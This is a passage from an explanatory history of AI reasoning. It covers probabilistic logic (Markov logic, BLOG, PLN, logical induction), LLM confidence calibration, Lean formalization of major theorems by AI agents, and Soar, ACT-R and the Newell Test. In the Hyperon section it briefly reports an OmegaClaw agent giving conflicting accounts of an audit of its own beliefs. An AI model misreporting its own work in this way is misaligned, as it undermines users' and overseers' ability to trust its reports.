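The tables also can't contradict each other, because one table per variable, given its parents, always defines exactly one distribution. Pearl pointed out that if an expert instead gives separate probabilities for each pair among three variables, the three sets of numbers will usually be inconsistent, and if the expert covers only two of the pairs, some questions have no answer. The expert's judgment about which variables affect which also still holds if the numbers are imprecise. This approach answers McCarthy and Hayes better than Cheeseman's reply does, because people mainly have to supply the kind of information they do have.

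Reasoning with Bayesian networks can still take a lot of computation. When there is only one path between any two variables, Pearl's method updates every belief quickly by passing messages between linked variables. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in arbitrary networks is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, so probably no fast method gives exact answers for every network.

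Networks are also limited to a fixed list of variables. Each house in Pearl's street needs its own burglary and alarm variables, so a network for five houses cannot represent a sixth. First-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their relations, can cover every house with one rule that begins "for every house *h*". Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in a language that, like a Bayesian network, has to treat every piece, square and move separately.

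A fixed list is even more awkward when nobody knows which objects exist. A radar blip could be a new aircraft, one detected earlier or a false alarm. In 2002 CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and Norvig because it failed to match differently written citations of the same book.

### General rules with probabilities

The obvious next step was to add probabilities to first-order logic itself. Haim Gaifman worked out the mathematics in 1964, and Joseph Halpern and Fahiem Bacchus developed it for AI around 1990. Their work cleared up part of the 1969 puzzle about "all" and "some". "90% of birds fly" describes the proportion of birds in one world that fly, while "Tweety flies with a probability of 90%" describes the total probability of the worlds in which Tweety flies. Halpern gave the two kinds of statement separate meanings and showed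 how to use them together.

But these logics share the weakness of Nilsson's. As Russell explains, each statement only rules out some probability distributions, and it is hard to write enough statements to leave exactly one. Gaifman's main result requires a probability for every statement about particular objects, plus infinitely many constraints on statements containing "some". Later systems were designed so that whatever a user wrote would define a single distribution.

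### Markov logic

Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos published Markov logic in 2006. Its author writes ordinary logical rules and gives each one a weight. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible, and a higher weight makes breaking the rule more costly. The probability of a world *x* is

P(*x*) = (1/*Z*) exp(*w*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …)

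where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of rule *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the number of cases in which that rule holds in *x*, and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take two rules, "a person doesn't smoke", with a weight of 1.10, and "two friends either both smoke or both don't", with a weight of 1.39. These weights are approximately the natural logarithms of 3 and 4, so each non-smoker multiplies a world's score by 3 and each matching pair of friends multiplies it by 4. Anna and Bob are friends:

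| Who smokes | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | 78% |
| Only Anna | 3 | 7% |
| Only Bob | 3 | 7% |
| Both | 4 | 9% |

The scores add up to 46, which is *Z*. Anna smokes in worlds that score 3 + 4 = 7, so the probability that she smokes is 7/46, or 15%. If we learn that Bob smokes, that probability rises to 4/7, or 57%. Any finite weights give a valid distribution for a finite group of people, so whoever writes the model can't introduce a contradiction by mistake.

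The weights are hard to interpret because each one's effect depends on the other rules and on how many objects there are. Suppose Carol joins and is friends with both Anna and Bob, but nobody knows whether she smokes. The same two rules now give Anna a 6% probability of smoking, even though there is no new evidence about smoking. Russell regards this as a basic flaw, since weights learned from one group may be wrong for a group of a different size. Domingos and three colleagues replied that Markov logic can express everything that first-order versions of Bayesian networks can, so it need not have the problem. That is a fair defence of what the language can represent, but someone who writes the natural rules will still have the problem.

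### BLOG

Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, in 2005. A BLOG model describes how to generate a world at random, including which objects are in it. For Pearl's alarms, the steps could be:

1. Choose the number of earthquake regions, from one to three.
2. Choose the number of houses in each region, from zero to four.
3. Decide whether each region has an earthquake and whether each house has a burglary, with the same probabilities as before.
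4. Decide whether each alarm sounds, using the alarm table.

Steps 3 and 4 are general rules that apply to any number of houses. The program works backwards from the observations to the worlds that could have produced them. Even this small model has 317,680,374 possible worlds. Each house has four possible states, so a region with up to four houses and a possible earthquake has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 states, and the total for one, two or three regions is 682 + 682<sup>2</sup> + 682<sup>3</sup>.

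BLOG can't list all the worlds in a larger model, so it samples them. It starts with one world that fits the evidence and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding a house or deciding that two names refer to the same person. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit worlds in proportion to their probability in the long run. It then estimates a statement's probability as the share of time it spent in worlds where the statement is true.

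Russell's most impressive example is NET-VISA, a system for detecting nuclear tests from seismic signals, about 90% of which are false alarms. It has to infer how many events took place, where, and when. In 2009 the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, and NET-VISA missed 11.1%.

### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel and three colleagues designed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) as the reasoning part of a complete AGI system and described it in a 2008 book. PLN gives each statement a strength, which is its estimated probability, and a confidence, which measures how much evidence is behind that estimate. The usual formula for confidence is *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* is a constant that the designer chooses. If *k* is 10, confidence is 0.5 after 10 observations and 0.99 after 990.

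Cheeseman had explained when this second number matters. Suppose a box prints a string of digits, and you want the probability that the next one is 7. The answer is 0.1 before you have seen any digits, and still 0.1 after you have seen 10,000 in which each numeral came up equally often. But the first estimate could easily change as you see more digits, and the second probably won't. That difference matters if you can wait for more digits before you bet, but not if you have to bet now.

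PLN chains statements together by assuming independence wherever it has no information. Suppose half the people in a town cycle, 60% own a helmet, 90% of cyclists own one, and 80% of students cycle. The figures imply that 30% of non-cyclists own a helmet. PLN then estimates that

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

or 78% of students own one. This assumes that student cyclists are like other cyclists. Without that assumption, and if there are few students, the figures are compatible with any answer from 0 to 100%. PLN gives a usable number where Nilsson's method would give an uninformative range, but the number is only as good as an assumption that nobody has checked. Over a long chain of such steps, the errors can add up.

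### The argument for one formalism

The case for combining logic and probability is that a general intelligence needs the strengths of both. It has to use general rules, which logic handles well, because it will keep meeting objects it has never seen and can't learn about each one separately. It also has to hold beliefs to different degrees, which probability handles well, because its information will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. Russell concludes that because "the world is uncertain and it has things in it," we have to unify the two.

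The best argument against giving each kind of reasoning its own module is that the two have to correct each other. In a program that reads citations, one module might pick out the title and pass its best guess to a second module, which looks for duplicates. The second module can't correct a wrong guess. A unified model works out the titles and the duplicates together. Each new citation of a paper makes the others easier to read, because all citations of the same paper must share one title. A model of this kind made between a third and a half as many errors as CiteSeer on four standard test sets.

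Russell also argues that concise rules are easier to learn. A single rule about every house can be learned from examples of all the houses, whereas a separate rule for each house can be learned only from examples of that house.

These are good reasons to combine logic and probability in a system that reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, which is the kind Russell has in mind, but they don't show that every general intelligence must be such a system. People apply general rules and hold graded beliefs, as far as anyone knows without assigning weights to formulas. In the published version of *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), one of Russell's key points is that unification "holds enormous promise for AI", which is a weaker claim than that it is necessary.

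Cheeseman's case for probability relied on a theorem by Richard Cox, which shows that if degrees of belief are single numbers that meet a few reasonable conditions, such as not depending on the order in which one considers the evidence, they must follow the laws of probability. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis objects that such theorems show only that some probabilistic model of the reasoning exists, not that it is useful for any particular task. For example, the model could have far too many numbers for anyone to estimate.

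### The cost of inference and the source of the rules

The strongest objection to unification concerned computing time. Logic and probability each require a lot of computation, and combining them multiplies the work. A program can apply a general rule by writing out a copy for every combination of objects and treating the copies as a Bayesian network. For a group of 1,000 people, a rule about three people ("a friend of a friend is a friend") produces a billion copies. Sampling avoids some of this work but can take a very long time to reach the relevant possible worlds. Gogate and Domingos (2016) acknowledged in *Probabilistic Theorem Proving* that researchers had proposed many languages combining logic and probability but had made slower progress on reasoning in them.

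Russell wrote that general-purpose reasoning in these languages "remains too slow" and that most real applications needed a custom algorithm. NET-VISA has one. This is a problem for the AGI-based case for these languages, because a machine that needs an engineer to design an algorithm for each new subject isn't general.

A related difficulty is obtaining the rules. Once someone has written them, a program can learn their probabilities or weights from data fairly easily, but inventing the rules and the concepts they use is much harder. Russell said that little was known about how to do this with a practical amount of computation. People can write the rules by hand instead, but the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc suggest how long that could take.

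Domingos and his colleagues thought Russell was too pessimistic on both points. They wrote that researchers had developed many efficient algorithms for reasoning in these languages and a wide variety for learning rules. Russell answered that this would be excellent news, because in full generality these problems include the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since an algorithm can work well on the problems people have tried without being guaranteed to work on others. Domingos's point matters more to someone building a tool to analyse a particular database, while Russell's matters more to someone building an AGI, which would constantly meet problems its designers hadn't tried.

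### Logical uncertainty

People are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. For example, they are unsure whether P equals NP. If asked whether the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π is a 7, a person would sensibly answer that there is about a 10% chance.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. The digits of π follow from its definition, so the statement that the digit is a 7 is either true in every possible world or false in every one, and its probability has to be 1 or 0. Nilsson's method has the same limitation, because its first step is to throw out every inconsistent combination of statements. A reasoner that can do this perfectly already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Cheeseman had mentioned the probability that a number is prime as an ordinary case of belief given evidence, but the standard theory does not account for it. The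 problem of assigning sensible probabilities to such statements became known as logical uncertainty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI, included logical uncertainty in the research agenda it published in 2014. Its researchers wanted to understand how a very capable machine should reason, so that they could work out in advance whether it would be safe. Such a machine would often have to reason about programs without being able to run them. For example, a machine that designs a more intelligent successor can't predict everything the successor will do, or it would already be as intelligent as the successor. It knows the successor's code but can't work out everything that follows from it, so its uncertainty is about logic rather than facts about the world.

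MIRI claimed that people would need a theory of logical uncertainty to understand an AGI they had built, not that they would need one to build it. This makes it a different kind of item from those on Russell's list, and a working AGI would not refute it.

### Truth in probabilistic logic, 2013

A machine that reasons about its own reasoning has to describe its own beliefs, and logic limits how it can do this. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of "this sentence is false", which is true exactly when it is false.

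Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked in 2013 whether probabilities could get around the problem. Take the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below one half", and suppose the system always knows its own probabilities exactly:

- If the probability is 0.4, the system knows that it is below one half. The sentence is then certainly true, so its probability should be 1.
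- If the probability is 0.5 or 0.6, the system knows that it is not below one half. The sentence is then certainly false, so its probability should be 0.

No value works, so Christiano and his colleagues weakened the requirement slightly. The system must know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. A value of 0.5 now works, because the system can be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 0.5, while remaining unsure whether the exact value is slightly below 0.5.

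They proved that one can assign probabilities in this way to every sentence of a language at once, including sentences about those same probabilities, without contradiction. So a system can describe its own degrees of belief with arbitrarily high precision, although Tarski's theorem still rules out a perfect description of truth. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but does not give a procedure for calculating one.

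### Logical induction, 2016

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for good beliefs about mathematics and an algorithm that meets it. The standard treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner sets its prices, traders buy or sell at those prices, and a separate program proves a few more theorems.

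Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 30 cents when each pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A trader can sell one share for each such digit, collecting 30 cents each time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. By continuing to sell, the trader can make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistake while risking only a limited loss.

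The logical induction criterion requires that no trader with an efficient strategy (one that a computer can carry out in polynomial time) can do this. Restricting traders to efficient strategies allows the reasoner to be uncertain. Bruno de Finetti's older argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. If the person offering the bets has unlimited time to calculate, avoiding every such set would take perfect knowledge of mathematics. Garrabrant's traders have limited time, so the reasoner can be unsure of a theorem as long as no quick method would reliably show the reasoner to be wrong.

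Several useful properties follow from this one requirement:

- The prices settle down over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program can list a series of provable statements, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities, often long before anyone proves them individually.
- If a series of digits has no pattern that an efficient strategy can detect, the reasoner learns to give each digit 10%.
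- The reasoner comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, to within a small error, much as in the 2013 result.

The algorithm works by simulating a growing list of possible traders and setting prices at which their combined trades can't make a profit. This takes far too much computation for practical use. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run. A logical inductor could assign a badly wrong probability to a particular theorem for a very long time and still meet the criterion, as long as no efficient trader can profit from such errors forever.

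## How probabilistic logic lost its place on the agenda

By the time "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) appeared in 2016, most AI researchers had moved to neural networks. Nobody had refuted probabilistic logic. Its old problems were slow inference and the need for someone to write the rules, and neural networks got good results without solving either.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) write that probabilistic logics ran into trouble partly because they were slow and largely left unexplained where their probabilities came from. Both favour combining logic with neural networks, so they have no motive to disparage logic. Statistical relational learning, the field that includes Markov logic, reduced the computation by restricting what its rules could express. Images and sound remained a problem. A black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 pixels has 2<sup>256</sup> possible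 states, and no expert can write down which of them show a cat.

### Learned features in place of written ones

Someone who builds a Bayesian network has to choose its variables, such as "burglary" and "alarm", but a deep network learns its own features, as the Toronto network did in 2012.

Speech recognition changed in two stages. The standard system was a hidden Markov model, a simple Bayesian network in which each speech sound depends on the one before it and produces the audio at that moment. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups reported that switching to a deep network to estimate which sound each slice of audio contained cut the word error rate on recorded phone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same training data. The hidden Markov model still did explicit inference over the sequence of sounds. Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model and used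 a single network to turn audio into text.

Google's older translation system had a table of phrases with estimated probabilities, and it searched for the most probable combination. In 2016 Google introduced a single neural network for translation. People who compared the two on simple sentences found about 60% fewer errors in the network's translations.

The probabilistic models that lost in speech and translation were not written in a language like Markov logic. Meng Qu, Yoshua Bengio and Jian Tang made a more direct comparison in 2019, on 2,708 machine-learning papers linked by their citations. Given the topics of 140 papers, each method predicted the topics of others. Markov logic, which can use rules such as "a paper usually has the same topic as the papers it cites", got about 75% right. A graph neural network, which learns to combine each paper's words with those of the papers linked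 to it, got about 82%. Thomas Kipf and Max Welling had already found a wider gap on NELL, a much larger collection of linked facts. With one labelled example per category, their graph network scored 66% and an older relational method scored 23%.

Qu, Bengio and Tang did best, at about 84%, with a hybrid that used neural networks to do inference in an explicit model of how topics depend on each other. The explicit model still added only about two points, on a task where someone had already supplied all the objects and links.

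### Rules and uncertainty in plain language

Language models removed that last restriction. A user can describe Pearl's alarm and its probabilities in English and ask how likely a burglary is, without first defining any variables.

Early language models were poor at causal inference. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions generated from small causal networks and put into words. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score rose to 70% when the prompt told it to carry out the inference explicitly, by writing out the graph, identifying the kind of question and deriving a formula before calculating.

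Models have since become far better at mathematics, and adding up the probabilities of eight possible worlds is no longer very difficult for them. The probabilities a model supplies itself, when a user asks how sure it is and gives no numbers, are harder to judge.

### Do the stated probabilities match outcomes?

A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an error of zero, even though this doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

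The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Take a model that gets 80% of questions right:

- If it always says 80%, it scores 0.8 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.2 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.16.
- If it always says 100%, it scores 0.20.
- If it says 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong, it scores 0.

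Training on text should produce good calibration. If a certain word follows a passage 70% of the time, a model minimises the expected number of bits by giving that word a probability of exactly 70%. OpenAI found good calibration in GPT-4 when it tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions. After training on text alone, the model's probabilities for its answers differed from its success rate by 0.7 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 7.4 points after the further training that made it an assistant.

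Most users see only a model's stated confidence, and recent studies have concentrated on that. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some required calculation, spatial reasoning or a particular word from a well-known book, and others were close to unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% every time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

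One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, against the volunteer's 70.5%. If both had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's actual confidence ratings halved that score, while Gemini's reduced its score by just over a quarter. The volunteer was therefore better at telling which answers were right, perhaps because someone who looks things up usually knows whether they found the answer in time. One person is weak evidence, and there are newer models than these.

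Language models are still overconfident overall, according to the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026). They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, as people usually are. Small models are much more overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when just asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

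### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's group had built Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) as the reasoning part of a whole mind, so its later choices are better evidence of the method's standing than those of researchers who had only used it for databases. PLN was part of OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of two earlier designs, Webmind and Novamente. Its centre is the Atomspace, a store of linked statements that every other part, including PLN, reads from and writes to. OpenCog's developers also spent years on software meant to learn a formal grammar from text, but language models became fluent first.

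By 2021 part of the community had begun a redesign called Hyperon. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) lists greater scalability and usability among the reasons. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) described it as a rewrite mostly from the ground up, with its own programming language, MeTTa. They placed language models "far from the core" of the system, though they expected the two to work together. Alexey Potapov, one of the main developers, named two challenges for Hyperon: scaling its store of knowledge to at least the amount of information that language models take in, and avoiding the brittleness of hand-written rules. A trial version of the store held 300 million items on five servers, which is large compared with Cyc but still very small compared with a language model.

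The same paper said that language models struggled with the systematic reasoning needed for groundbreaking theorems because they mostly recycle existing knowledge. This claim was reasonable in 2023, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made it outdated.

By 2026 the language model had a more central role. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes OmegaClaw, the first product of Hyperon research that an ordinary person can chat with. A standard language model handles the dialogue, and Hyperon adds a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. The agent does not yet have sophisticated inference control, a good way of choosing which reasoning step to take next, so the old problem of slow inference remains.

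Goertzel's evidence that the layer helps is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent. The agent found a real weakness in a mathematical argument about honesty by comparing the argument with an audit of seven of the agent's beliefs about itself. But the agent gave conflicting accounts of that audit, first reporting that an outside challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs, and later that the challenge had caught two. There was also no comparison with the same language model without Hyperon, so the conversation can't show what the symbolic part contributed.

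In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told Shapira that current language models can plug into an AGI's main loop as an "amazing knowledge oracle" but are not the centre of the AGI. He still thinks AGI needs other ideas alongside them. But in IT Brief Australia's coverage of a Hyperon framework release, he presented logic as one of several options for developers, including neural networks and evolutionary learning, which gives logic a smaller role than PLN had in 2008.

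Work on logical uncertainty lost its place at MIRI for a different reason. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time.

### Letting a language model write the rules

Language models have become a new source of rules for probabilistic languages. A program in such a language makes random choices and includes a statement of what someone observed. BLOG was an early language of this kind. A language model can now turn an English description into a probabilistic program, which a separate inference engine runs to calculate the probabilities. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) lists projects in which language models write programs in four probabilistic languages. *LLM-BI* (2025) presents a proof of concept in which a user states beliefs in plain words and a language model turns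 them into the parts of a Bayesian model.

This removes much of the labour that held back Cyc and Markov logic, but it doesn't ensure that the program is right. If the language model leaves out earthquakes when it writes a program for Pearl's alarm, the engine will calculate a 19% chance of burglary when the alarm sounds, close to the correct 18%. But if the radio then reports an earthquake, the answer will stay at 19% instead of dropping to 0.7%. The calculation is coherent, but the program omits something relevant, which is Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance.

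Probabilistic programs can also be used to train language models. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running such programs to generate training data, so that the language model learns to give suitable probabilities directly. After training, a user needs only the language model.

Neurosymbolic systems still use explicit rules, combined with neural networks. In DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network might give the first of two handwritten digits a 90% chance of being a 3 and the second an 80% chance of being a 5. A logical rule defines their sum. If no other likely readings add up to 8, the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Training on the correct sum, 8, strengthens the readings "3" and "5", so the network can learn to read digits without labels for individual digits.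 Someone still has to write the rule for addition, and exact inference still requires a lot of computation when there are many combinations.

### Logic as a checker

Logic without probabilities has done better in industry, mostly for checking designs that people have already written down. Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, gives the example of Amazon, whose engineers describe a distributed system in temporal logic and have a program search the possible orders of events for bugs. Some bugs appear only after more than 30 events in a particular order.

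In 2026 AI systems brought this kind of checking to mathematics on a huge scale. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Its core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. The kernel doesn't assign probabilities or assess whether an idea is promising.

Anthropic used it for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version in Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People set some priorities and offered encouragement, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

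The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of agents produced a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. In one case, described in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and used a different argument.

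Even people doing similar work had not expected this. On 3 September, a team led from Tsinghua University announced four theorems on the way to the classification, one of which had previously taken 15 people six years to formalise. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), in *China Science Daily*, reported that team member Zhou Yuan said the full classification was still very far off. Axiom announced the full classification less than eight weeks later.

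McCarthy had wanted machines to reach their conclusions by logic. In these projects, neural networks produce the ideas and a logic-based checker accepts or rejects them. The networks can be wrong most of the time as long as the checker catches their mistakes. The checker doesn't need to search, so it avoids the combinatorial explosion that search caused.

The division isn't complete, because symbolic structure has also helped agents plan and remember, as well as check. Anthropic reports that Claude also uses partly finished Lean proofs to test its own hypotheses while looking for new results. Its early attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that kept an explicit graph of which theorems depended on which.

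A checker's guarantee also depends on its code being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of a few lines pass. Lean's developers have fixed it. The bug doesn't mean Anthropic's 13 million lines are wrong, and rechecking a proof with corrected software is far easier than finding one.

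### Unnecessary, learned or still missing

One explanation for this history is that general intelligence never needed probabilistic logic. Another is that general intelligence does need it, but neural networks learn an equivalent. Or probabilistic logic may still be missing from systems that have to give guarantees.

Language models perform many tasks without explicit probabilistic logic, so those tasks don't require it, but the networks may still compute something equivalent. Neural networks can learn to do so. In 2021, Samuel Müller and colleagues trained networks on many artificial datasets drawn from a known distribution. Given a new dataset, the networks made predictions very close to the exact Bayesian answer without being given a formula for it. Unlike language models, however, those networks were trained specifically for this purpose.

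The evidence from general-purpose language models is mixed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one combination of the numbers inside a model as it answers gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is right, but an almost unrelated combination controls the confidence the model states. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found in 2024 that language models' probabilities for related events often broke the laws of probability, in ways that resembled human errors.

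Better experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could invent a subject that appears in no training text, state a few uncertain rules about it, and ask for the same probability in many wordings and with the evidence in different orders. If the answers stay within Nilsson's bounds and don't depend on the order, the network has probably learned something equivalent to probabilistic logic. If they are accurate on familiar subjects but incoherent on invented ones, the network has answered the familiar questions without learning such an equivalent. An even better test would find the numbers inside the network that represent "earthquake", raise them, and check whether its estimate for "burglary" falls by the amount that probability theory requires.

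The case for guarantees doesn't depend on what networks have learned. Belle and Marcus object that a neural network can predict outcomes that break a known constraint, and admit that training a network on logical rules doesn't ensure it will obey them. A separate checker can enforce a fixed rule, such as a maximum drug dose, but it can't prove that a patient will recover. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model's stated confidence is only more text, learned from how people express confidence rather than from how often they are right. *ConfidenceBench* suggests that this claim is too strong, since the best models' confidence does carry information about whether their answers are correct, but nothing guarantees that it will on the next question.

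ProbComp (2026), a project to scale up probabilistic programming as others have scaled up neural networks, promises systems that can report what they know, what they don't and why. That would be valuable, but a probabilistic program's answers follow from its assumptions and can be wrong if the assumptions are. Conformal prediction, a rival approach that needs no rules, uses a system's past mistakes to decide how many possible answers to list so that the list contains the right one, say, 90% of the time. It works with any neural network, but the guarantee holds only on average and only while new cases resemble the old ones.

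The fairest test would therefore compare explicit probabilistic models with neural networks on unfamiliar cases. Nuclear-test monitoring would suit this comparison because it already has a strong explicit model, NET-VISA. One could train a neural network on the same seismic records, add conformal prediction, and test both systems on a region or a kind of explosion missing from the data. If NET-VISA's probabilities stayed accurate and the network's didn't, probabilistic logic would still be useful for work of this kind, even if AGI can do without it.

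## Requirements for a whole mind: from Newell's criteria to the AGI roadmap of 2012

Probabilistic logic was a proposal for one part of a mind. Allen Newell, who had co-written the Logic Theory Machine and the General Problem Solver, doubted that researchers would ever arrive at a whole mind by studying its parts separately.

Newell first made this complaint about experimental psychology. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), a commentary on the papers at a symposium, listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's ability to see how many dots are on a card without counting them. It also listed 24 either-or questions behind their experiments, such as whether the mind works on several things at once or one at a time. Newell thought the papers were excellent, but he asked what psychology would look like after another thirty years of them. He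 wrote that psychologists never seemed to settle their questions and that matters "simply become muddier and muddier".

Newell's explanation was that people can do the same task in different ways. Someone working out 17 × 638 in their head could multiply 638 by 10 and by 7 and add the results, or multiply it by 20 and subtract three times 638. If an experimenter averages the times of people who used different methods, the average may not describe any of them. To identify which method a person used, the experimenter needs a theory of the mind's "control structure", which determines what step comes next. Most theories left this out, so anyone could explain an awkward result by supposing that the subjects had used some other method.

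Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task. They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it. Or they could write a single program that takes the instructions for many different tasks and performs them all, perhaps including a standard intelligence test. The single program became Newell's main project. He called it Soar, presented it as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until he died in 1992 (Mind Hacks, *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win*, 2015).

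In 1972 Newell complained that new work in psychology did not build on earlier work. He thought AI was in better shape because new programs improved on old ones, as Winograd's SHRDLU had. By the 2000s, researchers who wanted to build AGI were making much the same complaint about AI.

### Soar and ACT-R

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design of memories and processes meant to produce all of a mind's abilities. The knowledge in it changes from task to task, but the design stays the same, much as one computer can run many programs. Newell developed it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s. In outline, it works like this:

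1. Rules that match the current situation propose things to do next.
2. Other rules compare the proposals, and Soar carries out the preferred one.
3. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an "impasse". It makes resolving the impasse a new goal and works on that, for instance by trying each option in a simulation.
4. Once it has an answer, it stores a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the answer, so it won't have to work out the same thing again.

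Soar therefore learns while it works. In the late 1990s a team used it to simulate pilots in a military exercise with 5,000 participants, some of them human.

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a cognitive architecture designed to match people closely, including their speed and their mistakes. It stores facts separately from rules, and only one rule can act at a time. Each fact has an "activation" that depends partly on how recently and how often the system has used it:

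*B* = ln(*t*<sub>1</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + *t*<sub>2</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + …)

where *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the times since each use. The time needed to recall the fact is proportional to e<sup>−*B*</sup>. If the system has used a fact only once, this works out as the square root of the time since then, so a fact last used four hours ago takes twice as long to recall as one last used an hour ago. Related facts in the current situation can raise the activation, and a random element means that the system sometimes recalls the wrong thing.

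### The Newell Test

Newell published 13 criteria for a theory of the human mind in 1980 and a slightly different 13 in 1990, spending less than two pages on them each time. In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed the two lists into 12 criteria, proposed a way to measure each and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R and to "classical connectionism", their name for the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s, which learned by backpropagation or similar rules.

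| Criterion | Measure | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute anything a computer can, but with humanlike failures? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people, on its own assumptions about timing? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does it behave usefully in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
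| Dynamic behaviour | Can it produce agents that cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
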